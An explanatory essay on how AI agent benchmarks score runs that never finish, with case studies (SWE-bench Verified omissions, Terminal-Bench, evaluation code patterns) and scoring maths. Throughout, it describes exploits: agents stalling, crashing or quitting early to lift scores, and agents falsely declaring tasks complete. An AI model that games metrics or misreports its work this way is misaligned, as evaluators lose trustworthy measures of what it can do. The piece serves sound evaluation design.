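# How Metrics Treat Tasks That Never Finish, and the Exploits This Invites in AI Evaluation

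## How a run can end, and why the metric must put a value on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the work. Many attempts end without a result that can be scored, because the agent runs out of time, a server goes down, the model declines the request, or the program that checks the answers breaks. The benchmark still has to report a number, so its designers must decide how to score those attempts. Sometimes they do this by accident, by leaving it to however the software handles an empty result. The choice can change scores and rankings, and it can allow an agent to get its best score by not finishing.

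*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, describes a typical coding task in which an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Suppose the agent gets 60 minutes. One attempt at the task is a run. Anthropic calls it a trial, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from numerical feedback on its own attempts, it is called an episode or rollout. When the agent stops, a grader checks the result, in this case by running automated tests that try an empty password and check that the system rejects it. A metric then summarises the graded runs as a number, most simply the share that passed. Developers can also use the grade as a reward, with a training algorithm adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

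A task's resource limits are as much a part of it as its instructions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task as "a timed exam" with an instruction, a computing environment, a reference solution, a test, and a budget of time, memory and processors. The paper studies Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out at a command line.

### The endings

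With the login task and its 60-minute limit, a run can end in seven ways.

| Ending | What the record shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | The agent submitted a fix after 41 minutes and the tests passed | Little, if the tests are sound |
| Wrong result | The agent submitted a fix and the tests failed | Whether the tests rejected a valid fix |
| Cut off by a limit | The agent was still working at 60 minutes | Whether it would have finished, and when |
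| Agent gives up or declines | The agent stopped early without a fix | Whether it could have done the task |
| Agent crashes | The agent's own software stopped with an error | How far the model would have got |
| Infrastructure fails | A server, network or model provider failed | Nearly everything about the agent's ability |
| Grader fails | The agent finished, but no verdict exists | Whether the work is right |

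An unfinished run is one that ends without a gradable result, whatever the cause. Real runs can be harder to classify, because an agent that times out may still leave work that can be graded. Terminal-Bench runs its tests on whatever state the agent leaves when time expires, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timeouts graded this way passed. For example, an agent might have repaired the login at minute 50 and still be double-checking at minute 60. A timed-out run can also contain a wrong answer. The instructions for classifying failures in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that collects agent benchmarks in a common format, allow both labels on the same run, since the half-done work may already contain a mistake.

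How runs most often end depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for long technical tasks and examined 660 runs that fell short. In 79% of them, time ran out while the agent was still working. In 19% the agent stopped on its own, and about 3% ended in an error in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of its 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished when required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. A higher limit would therefore help many of the agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* but few of those in *BABA-Bench*.

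An agent's own account is a poor guide to how its run ended. In *BABA-Bench*, agents clearly claimed in 717 closing summaries that the case was complete, but 32% of those summaries came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome. A grader that inspects only the final state would treat such a run as a wrong result, while a log analyst might classify it as giving up.

Refusals become more visible as time limits loosen. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set a flat limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never hit. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and answers that exceeded the cap on output length. The team removed two tasks because of refusals.

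It is hard to separate an agent's failures from the infrastructure's. *MANGO Arena* (2026) put language models in charge of companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call to a model failed, the simulation entered an order of zero units and logged a rule violation. In the first round, this happened to 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and to 8 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. These entries raised both the measured instability of the orders and the violation count. The Luna calls failed because they exceeded an account limit of 20 requests per minute, which is an infrastructure failure. But in a later round, seven DeepSeek calls failed because the model spent its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. That is closer to a failure by the agent, like running out of time in an exam. The simulation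 recorded a zero order in both cases. *MANGO Arena* recommends counting the cases where "the agent never decided" separately from the agent's decisions.

Sometimes nobody can determine why a run ended. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an experiment on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, lists 105 unscored attempts. Provider faults explain 49 and failed validation checks explain 11. The other 45 have no recorded exit status or reason.

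A grader failure can lower a run's score or raise it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares two software libraries for training models. If the reward function crashes, one library records a zero, the score of a bad answer, while the other marks the reward as absent. In one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted work they should have rejected. Buchanan and colleagues saw the pass rate drop from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

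### Failed, censored or missing

A plain failure is fully known: the agent submitted a fix, and the fix failed the tests. A missing outcome is one that nobody recorded, for example because the grader crashed. A censored outcome is partly known. If the agent is still working at minute 60, we know only that its completion time exceeds 60 minutes.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines the observed value as min(*T*, *C*), the smaller of the number of steps the agent needs to succeed (*T*) and the number it may take (*C*). The same formula works for minutes. Under a 60-minute limit, a run that succeeds after 41 minutes contributes 41, and a run still going at the limit contributes 60 plus a note that the true value is larger. Dropping the note and averaging the 60 with the other values makes the agent look faster than it is.

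Whether a timeout counts as censored or as failed depends on the question. If a manager asks whether the agent fixes the login within the hour, a run that times out at one hour is a failure. If the manager asks how long the fix takes, the same run is censored, because it gives only a lower limit. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) connects the two questions in a benchmark for robot arms that move objects between bins. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the robot succeeds by time *t*. The success rate at a time limit τ is *F*(τ), a single point on that curve. Arkhangelskiy estimates the whole curve with Kaplan-Meier estimation, a standard method for censored times, and treats timeouts as censored because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". An object that the robot has knocked out of reach gets a completion time of infinity, because no extra time would help.

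With language-model agents, it is harder to tell a run that needs more time from one that will never succeed, because an agent repeating the same steps also looks busy. Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit by a factor of up to 32. Most timeouts disappeared, but some tasks stayed unsolved, so some of the runs cut off by the short limit would have failed even with the extra time.

An outage reverses the classification. If the server dies at minute 20 of the login task, we don't know whether the agent would have finished within the hour, so that outcome is missing. The run's duration is censored at 20 minutes, provided the outage had nothing to do with how the work was going.

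A benchmark can keep these distinctions in its records even if its headline score doesn't reflect them. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology data-analysis problems, scores both crashes and runs that exceed 100 steps as failures, but flags only the crashes as missing, so a later analyst can identify the crashes and score them differently.

### Why the finished runs are not a fair sample

Whether it is safe to ignore unfinished runs when judging an agent depends on why their results are missing. Researchers still distinguish between these reasons as the statistician Donald Rubin did in 1976.

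Results are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the task, the agent or the quality of the work. A power cut that stops every run on one machine is close to this, if the scheduler assigned runs to machines at random. The remaining runs are then a smaller but still representative sample.

Rubin calls results "missing at random", a somewhat confusing phrase, when their absence depends only on recorded information. Suppose tasks with large downloads crash more often, but among runs of the same task, crashes are unrelated to the quality of the work. The overall average is then skewed because it includes too few runs of the download-heavy tasks. An analyst can correct it by computing a rate for each task and weighting the tasks equally.

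Results are missing not at random when their absence depends on what they would have been, even after the analyst accounts for everything on record. For example, an agent might write a login fix with an endless loop that hangs the tests. The grader then fails on exactly the runs where the work was bad, and reweighting the graded runs will not reveal this.

People often classify cases as harmless too readily. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats empty responses from slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as missing completely at random. This is doubtful for refusals, which probably cluster on particular tasks, because a model is more likely to decline a request about bypassing passwords than one about sorting a spreadsheet. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment shows how much an exclusion can matter. Leaving out seven lines of harness development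 that contained an affected run reduced the measured gain on unseen games to 1.02 points, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that all seven excluded lines had originally improved.

Timeouts are almost never random, because harder tasks take longer and longer runs are more likely to reach the limit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer work, gives indirect evidence of this. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour, and on none of the tasks that take a person over two hours. The share of tasks needing 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% in the shorter group to 42.9% in the longer one. Timeout rates also differ between agents. On the same 153 everyday web tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the 30-minute limit without passing in 2.0% of runs and GLM-5 in 48.4%. Excluding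 timeouts would therefore remove almost half of GLM-5's runs but very few of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Judging all runs by the ones that finished is survivorship bias. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It finishes all the easy tasks and gets 45 right. On the hard tasks, it runs out of time on 40, finishes 10 and gets 5 right. Its score on the tasks it finished is 50 out of 60, or 83%, although it solved only half of the 100 tasks it attempted.

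*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem on scientific tasks, where unfinished runs received no score and the share of runs that finished varied from 62% to 95% by task. When small and medium-sized models were given more time, more runs finished, but the average score among finished runs fell. Part of the drop may come from weak attempts that reached submission only because of the longer limits, but this cannot explain all of it, because the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every limit. A reader who saw only the average for finished runs would conclude that extra time did harm, and would miss that more runs finished.

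### What the metric can do, and what an agent can gain

Designers have a handful of treatments to choose from:

- Drop the run, so that it leaves the denominator, the set of runs over which the score is an average.
- Score it zero, like a wrong answer.
- Penalize it, with a score below that of a wrong answer.
- Assign a default value, such as half credit.
- Impute a result, that is, fill the gap with an estimate from similar runs.
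- Model it as censored, and let a statistical method use the fact that it took longer than the limit.
- Report bounds: compute the score once as if every unfinished run had failed and once as if every one had succeeded.

The right choice depends on the estimand, the quantity that the score should estimate. Many developers don't state their choice. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed runs next to the headline score. The most common practice was to drop failures without showing how many there were.

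Each of these treatments gives an unfinished run a value, even those that seem to avoid it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores *w*, and an unfinished run scores *d*. An agent with probability *p* of getting the task right has an expected score of *p* + (1 − *p*)*w* from an honest attempt, so it gains by not finishing whenever *d* is larger than that. With *w* = 0 and half credit for unfinished runs, the agent gains by stalling on any task where its chance is below 50%. Scoring unfinished runs zero removes this advantage only if wrong answers score at least zero. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the agent still gains by stalling on any task where its chance is below 20%.

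Leaving a run out of an average has the same effect as giving it the mean score of the remaining runs, because adding a value equal to the average does not change the average. The agent that succeeds on 83% of the runs it finishes can therefore raise its expected score by abandoning any task on which its chance of success is below 83%.

An exploit is behaviour that raises the score without doing more of the task, and nobody has to intend it. If the metric drops hung runs, a developer who tries two prompts and keeps the one with the higher score will favour the prompt under which hard tasks hang. Training has the same effect faster, because it makes whatever earned the higher reward more frequent. Anthropic warns more generally, "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization", and gives the example of a test that checks whether an agent searches the web when it should, but not whether it refrains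 when it should not search.

The danger is greatest for endings the agent can cause. It can stall, decline, stop early, or produce output the grader can't process. It can also fill the machine's memory and cause a crash that looks much like a machine fault in the log. Excusing infrastructure failures is therefore less safe than it seems, even though an agent usually can't take down a provider's servers.

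## Deciding which runs count

Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A gets 60 right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 unfinished. Agent B gets 54 right and 6 wrong and leaves 40 unfinished. If the benchmark counts unfinished runs as failures, it divides by 100 for both agents and A wins 60% to 54%. If it drops unfinished runs, it divides by 80 for A and by 60 for B, and B wins 90% to 75%.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, if it crashes instead of answering wrongly |
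|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Unfinished | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Score if unfinished runs count as failures | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Score if unfinished runs drop out | 75% | 90% | 100% |

Dropping unfinished runs is the same as dividing an agent's overall score by the share of runs it finishes. B has 90% as many correct answers as A but only 75% as many finished runs, so the division raises B's score more and puts B ahead. The ranking reverses whenever the trailing agent is proportionally further behind in finished runs than in correct ones.

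Which score is more useful depends on why some runs didn't finish. Someone who needs tasks done should prefer A, which completes six more of them. But if B's 40 unfinished runs all came from a power cut, 90% is a better guide to how B normally performs. If nobody recorded the causes, we can't tell from the results which agent is better, because B might have solved anywhere from 54 to 94 tasks if every run had finished.

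The last column shows what A could gain under the dropping rule. If it crashes on the 20 tasks it would have got wrong, its score rises to 100%, although it solves nothing new. A can gain even if it picks out its wrong answers imperfectly. If it crashes on ten tasks it would have failed and, by mistake, on five it would have solved, it scores 55 out of 65, or 85%, which is ten points higher than before despite five fewer tasks solved.

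### How evaluation code treats failed runs

A few lines of code often determine which runs count, and few readers of a score will look at them. Masters and colleagues found no failure counts beside the headline scores of 50 repositories. They selected those repositories by category rather than at random, and the categories include coding benchmarks, training frameworks, general evaluation libraries, and tests of agents on websites and phones. To qualify, a repository had to have been updated within the past 12 months, produce a number that a paper might cite, and calculate that number itself. OpenHands, a well-known agent platform, didn't qualify because its scoring code is in a separate repository.

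In April 2026 the team downloaded a fixed version of each repository and read how the code handles crashes, missing results and unreadable output. They accepted a claim only if they could point to the lines that produce the behaviour. They found seven recurring patterns:

- A reward function crashes and the code records a zero.
- The code discards a whole group of attempts at a task because they all received the same score.
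- The code saves results only when a run exits cleanly, so an interrupted run never reaches the results file.
- The code averages over the runs that reached the scoring step and keeps no count of the others.
- A tool call fails partway through a run and the code throws away the entire run, including the steps already completed.
- A language model acting as judge replies in an unexpected format, and the code substitutes a fixed score.
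- Developers build a training set from the runs that a flawed scoring rule marked correct, which passes the flaw on to the next model.

The team rated each repository from 0 (all failures appear alongside the metrics) to 3 (a failure changes the number a paper would cite). Eleven entries received a 3. Thirty-one received a 2 because a reader of the published results could not tell that anything had gone wrong. Nine received a 1 because the code logs failures but leaves them out of the average without counting them by type. None received a 0. There are 51 entries because the library simple-evals appears twice, with a 3 for one of its tests and a 1 for the rest.

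These ratings describe what the code would do with a failed run. They don't measure how many runs fail in practice or how far the scores move, and a hand-picked sample can't show how common each pattern is. Code can also get a poor rating without dropping failures. Aider, a coding assistant with its own benchmark, keeps crashed runs in the denominator and counts them as failures. It received a 2 because its results don't show how many of the failures were crashes.

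WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, has one of the simplest forms of the problem. When an error interrupts a task, the code logs the error and moves on to the next task. At the end, it averages the scores it has collected, which leaves out any task that crashed. AgentBench, which tests language models in several simulated environments, gets the same result by explicitly filtering out runs with a recorded error before calculating accuracy. If agent B's unfinished runs all ended in errors, B would score 90% under either rule.

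MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, drops some answers during grading. A judge model reads each answer and is supposed to give its rating in a fixed format. If the code can't find a rating, it records −1, and it removes every −1 before averaging. The code also discards unreadable verdicts when the judge compares two answers side by side. This would be fairly harmless if the judge's formatting errors were random, but garbled or very long answers are probably more likely to cause them, in which case the average leaves out some of the worst answers.

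SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and its grader labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score that Masters and colleagues criticise is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, so a model that answers only 10 of 100 questions, all correctly, scores 100%. This score can help a user judge how far to trust the answers a model does give. However, the code also records "not attempted" when it can't parse the grader's reply, so grading faults are left out of the denominator along with the questions the model declined to answer.

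### Missing patches on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks for a patch (a set of code changes), which the project's tests then check. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators reviewed for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

Even on this one benchmark, programs treat the same event differently. Masters and colleagues consider a container, the isolated environment in which the tests run, that times out halfway through. The official grader counts a failure. A training library called verifiers may retry and record a success. By the team's reading of the code, two agent programs, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, would leave the task out of the file they submit for grading. SWE-agent also leaves out runs that crashed or that it stopped for exceeding a cost limit, and an agent has considerable influence over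 whether either happens.

The team measured the effect on two public submissions that use the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as unsolved, and by 13.3 points if only submitted patches count.

These two gaps also reveal roughly how many tasks each system solved. A gap of 15.6 points on 500 tasks is 78 tasks, so if SWE-agent solved *a* tasks, Agentless solved *a* + 78. Counting only submitted patches gives:

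(*a* + 78)/496 − *a*/450 = 0.133

The solution for *a* is about 118, or between 116 and 120 allowing for rounding. With 116 tasks solved, SWE-agent scores 23.2% on all 500 tasks and 25.8% on those for which it submitted a patch. With 194 solved, Agentless scores 38.8% and 39.1%. Excluding tasks without a submitted patch therefore adds 2.6 percentage points to SWE-agent's score and only 0.3 to Agentless's.

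The ranking doesn't change here because Agentless is so far ahead. SWE-agent would have needed about 200 missing patches, instead of 50, to overtake it under the dropping rule. But a shift of 2.3 points could easily change the order of systems with similar scores.

Masters and colleagues treat 15.6 points as the reported gap, which implies that the public scores count a missing patch as unsolved. Elsewhere they write that SWE-bench removes empty patches from the denominator. Both can be true if the grading code skips empty patches and the leaderboard then divides by all 500 tasks. Anyone who calculates a pass rate from the grading output alone would then get a higher score than the leaderboard's.

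### Reporting on 477 of 500 tasks

Developers sometimes leave out whole tasks instead of individual runs. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that the model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. This score omitted 23 of the 500 tasks, "whose solutions could not run on our infrastructure". The announcement added that counting those tasks as zero would lower the score to 52.1%. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7%.

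OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August, with the same 23 tasks omitted, but gave no adjusted figure. GPT-5's score on the full set would be 71.5% (74.9% × 477/500) if it had failed every omitted task, and 4.6 points higher, at 76.1%, if it had solved them all.

That range matters when competitors use a different denominator. Anthropic noted in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.1 that its Claude 4 scores covered all 500 tasks, while the OpenAI scores covered 477. A model that scored 73% on the full set would appear to trail GPT-5's 74.9%, even though it might have solved more of the 500 tasks.

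In September 2025, OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's score in that announcement was 72.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. This is inside the range, and if nothing else had changed, it would mean that GPT-5 solved about 7 of the 23 omitted tasks, which would make them much harder than average for GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have changed its setup between August and September, and repeated runs of the same model also vary.

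OpenAI published the names of the omitted tasks, and the list for GPT-5 is identical to the one for GPT-4.1, so nobody chose the tasks to suit GPT-5's results. The reason for the omission is less clear. One passage of the GPT-5 announcement describes tasks that "could not run", and another describes tasks whose solutions "did not reliably pass". A test that never runs is a different problem from a test that sometimes rejects a correct solution. "Solutions" probably means the reference solutions supplied with the benchmark, in which case both problems come from the task and OpenAI's machines, not from the model.

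The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, explains its exclusions more fully. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on the group's infrastructure. Typical causes are tests that need internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and projects that conflict with the specified versions of other software. At worst, the omission could change a score by 3.2 points. To estimate the actual effect, the group checked the benchmark developers' own leaderboard, where the tasks do run. At least one run there had solved 11 of the 16 tasks, and removing all 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The score comparison covers a single model, but few developers who leave tasks out publish any such check.

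Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks before moving to the full set. OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified, citing remaining faults in the tests.

### When it is fair to leave a run out

The case for excluding some runs is strong. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and a server outage stops 10 of its 100 runs at random. Counting those runs as failures lowers its expected score to 54%, a six-point drop caused by the server. Dropping them brings the expected score back to 60%, the same as for an identical agent tested without an outage.

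The argument works only if the interruption is unrelated to how well the agent would have done, and a label such as "infrastructure error" doesn't guarantee this. For example, Masters and colleagues found that the evaluation library lighteval returns the same empty response when a provider's content filter blocks a request and when repeated calls to the provider fail. It scores both as wrong. Excluding both would be no better, because content filtering, like refusal, isn't random.

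Dropping interrupted runs can distort a score even when the agent did not cause the outages, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose a server has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of a run. An agent solves all of 50 easy tasks in 10 minutes each and fails all of 50 hard tasks after 60 minutes each, so its true score is 50%. If interrupted runs are dropped, about 45 easy runs and 27 hard runs remain on average, which raises the score to roughly 62% because most of the dropped runs would have been failures.

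An evaluator should exclude a run only for a cause that the agent could not have influenced and that was listed before anyone saw the results. The evaluator should then rerun the task if possible.

To establish that the agent had no influence, an evaluator needs more than an error message. Good evidence would be that other agents failed on the same servers at the same moment, or that the benchmark's reference solution fails in the same way. If the cause remains unclear, the safer choice is to count a failure. An honest agent will sometimes lose a point to bad luck, but no agent can then gain by crashing. Applied to common causes, the rule gives roughly these treatments:

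| Cause | Could the agent have influenced it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage that hits every agent at once | No | Rerun the task |
| Reference solution fails on the evaluator's machines | No | Repair the task, or exclude it for every agent |
| Account reaches its limit on requests | Partly, since some agents send more requests | Raise the limit and rerun every agent |
| Memory or disk space runs out | Yes | Count a failure |
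| Run reaches its time or cost limit | Yes | Count a failure |
| Content filter blocks a reply | Yes, in most cases | Count a failure and report the number |
| Grader cannot process the output | Possibly | Repair the grader and regrade the saved output |

Setting the list of causes in advance prevents a bias that can arise without any dishonesty. People naturally look for excuses only when a run fails. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and a brief network fault affects 10 of the runs, 6 successes and 4 failures, without changing any result. Excluding all 10 leaves 54 successes out of 90, which is still 60%. An analyst who checks only the failures will exclude just the 4 affected failures, raising the score to 60 out of 96, or 62.5%. The remedy is to search the logs of all runs, including successful ones, for the listed causes.

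Rerunning an interrupted task is better than dropping it because rerunning puts the task back into the average. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, rerunning each interrupted task until a run avoids an outage brings the score back to 50%. Some bias remains because slow attempts at a given task are still more likely to be interrupted than quick ones. The evaluator should publish the number of reruns. OpenAI Evals, a library for testing models, retries certain failed requests without limit, and Masters and colleagues point out that such failures can go unseen in a long evaluation.

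Rerunning tasks that the agent itself failed to finish would be a mistake. Suppose that on each attempt at a task, an agent has a 30% chance of solving it, a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer and a 60% chance of running out of time. An evaluator who repeats the attempt until the agent answers will record a success 30/(30 + 10) = 75% of the time, the same score as dropping the timeouts would give. Such reruns would often produce an answer. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran each agent configuration five times on their scientific tasks, 42% of the configurations finished on some attempts and not on others.

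### Averages over successful runs

A benchmark can include every run in its success rate and still use a smaller denominator for its other measures. Wiedmann and colleagues do this with their scientific tasks, where unfinished runs get no score. On three of these tasks, they measure how much of the gap between a bare language model and a specialist scientific model the agent closes. The average is 0.854 for RNA folding, 0.844 for a DNA classification task and 0.750 for estimating the distance of galaxies.

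Agents finished only 61.7% of their RNA folding runs, compared with 89.3% and 76.3% on the other two tasks. If an unfinished run counts as closing none of the gap, the average falls to 0.53 for RNA folding and to 0.75 and 0.57 for the other two, which moves RNA folding from first place to last. Readers can do this calculation because the completion rates appear in the same table as the outcomes.

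Averaging cost over successful runs alone can leave out most of the money spent. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public records from MAESTRO, a test suite for multi-agent systems. The median successful run used 11,586 tokens and the median failed run used 78,523, almost seven times as many. If those figures were typical and half of all runs failed, the average over successes would be about 12,000 tokens, but the system would use about 90,000 tokens for each task it solved.

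Averaging cost over successes alone can reverse a comparison between agents. If agent A spends $2 on every run, and agent B spends $1 on each success and $5 on each of its other 46 runs, B's average success costs half as much as A's. But across all runs, A spends $200 to solve 60 tasks, or $3.33 each, while B spends $284 to solve 54, or $5.26 each.

The total cost of all runs divided by the number of solved tasks is therefore a better measure for anyone paying the bill. An agent can still lower this figure by quickly giving up on hard tasks. That is a real saving for the user, as long as evaluators report the success rate alongside the cost so the user can see what the agent gave up.

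The total should also include retries. SWE-agent counts the cost of every attempt, while mini-swe-agent counts only the last one, and Masters and colleagues put the difference at 30% to 100% on tasks that need a retry. They describe SWE-agent's figure as an overstatement, which is fair if the aim is to measure the cost of a successful attempt, but a customer usually pays for the failed attempts too. If the evaluator's own server caused the retry, the evaluator should record the extra cost separately, for the same reason that an outage shouldn't count as the agent's failure.

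The same selection affects step counts. Masters and colleagues examined 908 attempts by COPRA, a system that uses a language model to search for formal proofs of competition mathematics problems. All 44 attempts that ended after one step succeeded, but only 74 of the other 864 did. One-step attempts make up 37% of the successes but only 5% of all attempts. An average over successes would measure how long COPRA takes on problems that are easy for it, and would be a very poor guide to a typical problem.

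An improvement can even make an agent look slower. If an agent solves 50 tasks in 10 minutes each, its average time over successes is 10 minutes. A new version solves the same tasks just as quickly, and also solves 20 harder ones in 40 minutes each. Its average rises to almost 19 minutes, although it isn't slower on any task. Comparing the two versions on the 50 tasks that both solve would show that they are equally fast, but would leave out the 20 tasks that only the new version solves.

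## Choosing the score of a run with no result

An unfinished run that stays in the denominator needs a score. Most benchmarks give it zero, but whether zero is right depends on the estimand, the quantity the benchmark is meant to estimate. Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, because patients in drug trials often stop taking the drug, add another one, or die before the final measurement.

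Their standard guideline is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called ICH E9(R1). ICH is the international council that sets technical requirements for medicines. The guideline uses the term "intercurrent events" for events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Researchers should decide how to handle these events before they design the trial, because the decision determines what the trial measures.

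ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data. A patient who stops the drug because of side effects has had an intercurrent event. If the trial closes before anyone can observe a patient's outcome, that outcome is missing. For an agent, a timeout or a refusal is an intercurrent event, while a verdict lost in a grader crash is missing data. The recorded label can be wrong, as in ICH's example of a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up" who actually stopped because the treatment wasn't working. Similarly, a run labeled "infrastructure error" may actually have ended in an intercurrent event.

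### Five ways to treat an interruption

ICH describes five strategies, each suited to a different question. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a one-hour limit, solves 48, gets 12 wrong and runs out of time on 40.

| ICH strategy | In a drug trial | For the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Count a patient who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure | Count a timeout as a failure | 48% |
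| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if extra medication had not been available | Estimate the result without the one-hour limit (suppose eight hours would add 15 solved tasks) | 63% |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms up to the patient's death | Grade the work as it stands at the cut-off (suppose 5 of the 40 pass) | 53% |
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement whether or not the patient took extra medication | Use the final result whether or not something interrupted the run | None, because the limit ends the run |
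| Principal stratum | Compare treatments among patients who would tolerate the test drug | Compare two agents on tasks that both would finish (suppose there are 50, and this agent solves 42) | 84% |

The composite strategy is the easiest to apply to agents. ICH considers it especially suitable for deaths, since a trial that reported only survivors' average health would omit the most important outcome.

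The treatment policy strategy works only if the run continues after the interruption. If a provider drops the connection for two minutes and the agent then carries on, the evaluator can ignore the gap and grade the final result. A hard cut-off leaves no later result to grade, which is also why ICH rules out the strategy for deaths.

An evaluator who uses the hypothetical strategy has to specify the hypothetical. "Without the limit" could mean two hours or eight, and the scores would differ. For a server outage, the hypothetical is clear, and a rerun estimates the score directly. But ICH doubts that it is useful to ask how patients who quit because of side effects would have done if they had continued, because being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be a sign of a poor outcome. Asking how an agent would have scored if its own program hadn't crashed is of similarly doubtful use.

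The principal stratum is easy to confuse with the score among finishers, which in this example is 48 out of 60, or 80%. ICH warns against comparing the patients who completed each treatment, because the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the drugs. A trial patient usually receives only one of the treatments, but two agents can attempt the same benchmark task, so an evaluator can see which tasks both finish. These tasks only approximate the principal stratum, because an agent may finish a task on one attempt and not on the next. The tasks both agents finish also tend to be the easier ones, so the evaluator should report how many there are.

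An evaluator can combine strategies, for example by counting timeouts as failures (composite) and rerunning tasks after an outage (hypothetical). ICH expects such combinations to be common.

### When an attempt pays

As before, let a correct result score 1 and no result score *d*, and write the score of a wrong result as −*c*. An attempt with probability *p* of success beats no result when *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *d*, which rearranges to

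*p* > (*c* + *d*)/(1 + *c*)

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. To maximize its score, an agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above this threshold.

| Wrong result | No result | Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Always guess |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | Always guess |
| −1 | 0 | 1/2 | Attempt if success is more likely than failure |
| −3 | 0 | 3/4 | Attempt if the chance of success is above 75% |
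| Any penalty | 1 | 1 | Never attempt |

The first two rows show that a penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if an unfinished run receives the same penalty. In the last row, an agent that is certain to succeed gains nothing by attempting the task, and any other agent lowers its expected score by doing so.

The calculation changes if each further step deducts *k* points from the agent's score. Let *h* be the hazard, here the chance that the next step completes the task given that no earlier step did. If the agent quits now, it gets *d*. If it takes one more step and then quits if the task is still incomplete, it expects *h* + (1 − *h*)*d* − *k*. The extra step raises the expected score when *h* > *k*/(1 − *d*). With a penalty of 0.02 per step and no credit for quitting, the agent should continue as long as each step has more than a 2% chance of finishing the task. Half credit for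 quitting raises this threshold to 4%, so the agent gives up sooner.

That rule considers only the next step, which is too short a horizon for tasks that need preparation. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with no chance of success until the last one, which succeeds 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the attempt loses 0.40 in penalties and earns 0.60 on average, so it is worth making. With a penalty of 0.04, it loses 0.80, and the agent does best not to start. A step penalty therefore discourages long tasks more than short ones with the same chance of success, and discounting later rewards has a similar effect.

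Giving different scores to different endings allows another exploit. If quitting scores 0 and a timeout scores −0.5, an agent that is about to run out of time does better by quitting just before the limit. The log would then show fewer timeouts, although the agent solves no more tasks.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Researchers have studied the attempt threshold most closely for factual questions, where the equivalent of an unfinished run is an abstention, such as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that ordinary scoring rewards hallucination, meaning confident, plausible falsehoods. If an abstention and an error both score zero, the threshold is zero, because the best guess always has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected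 score than abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

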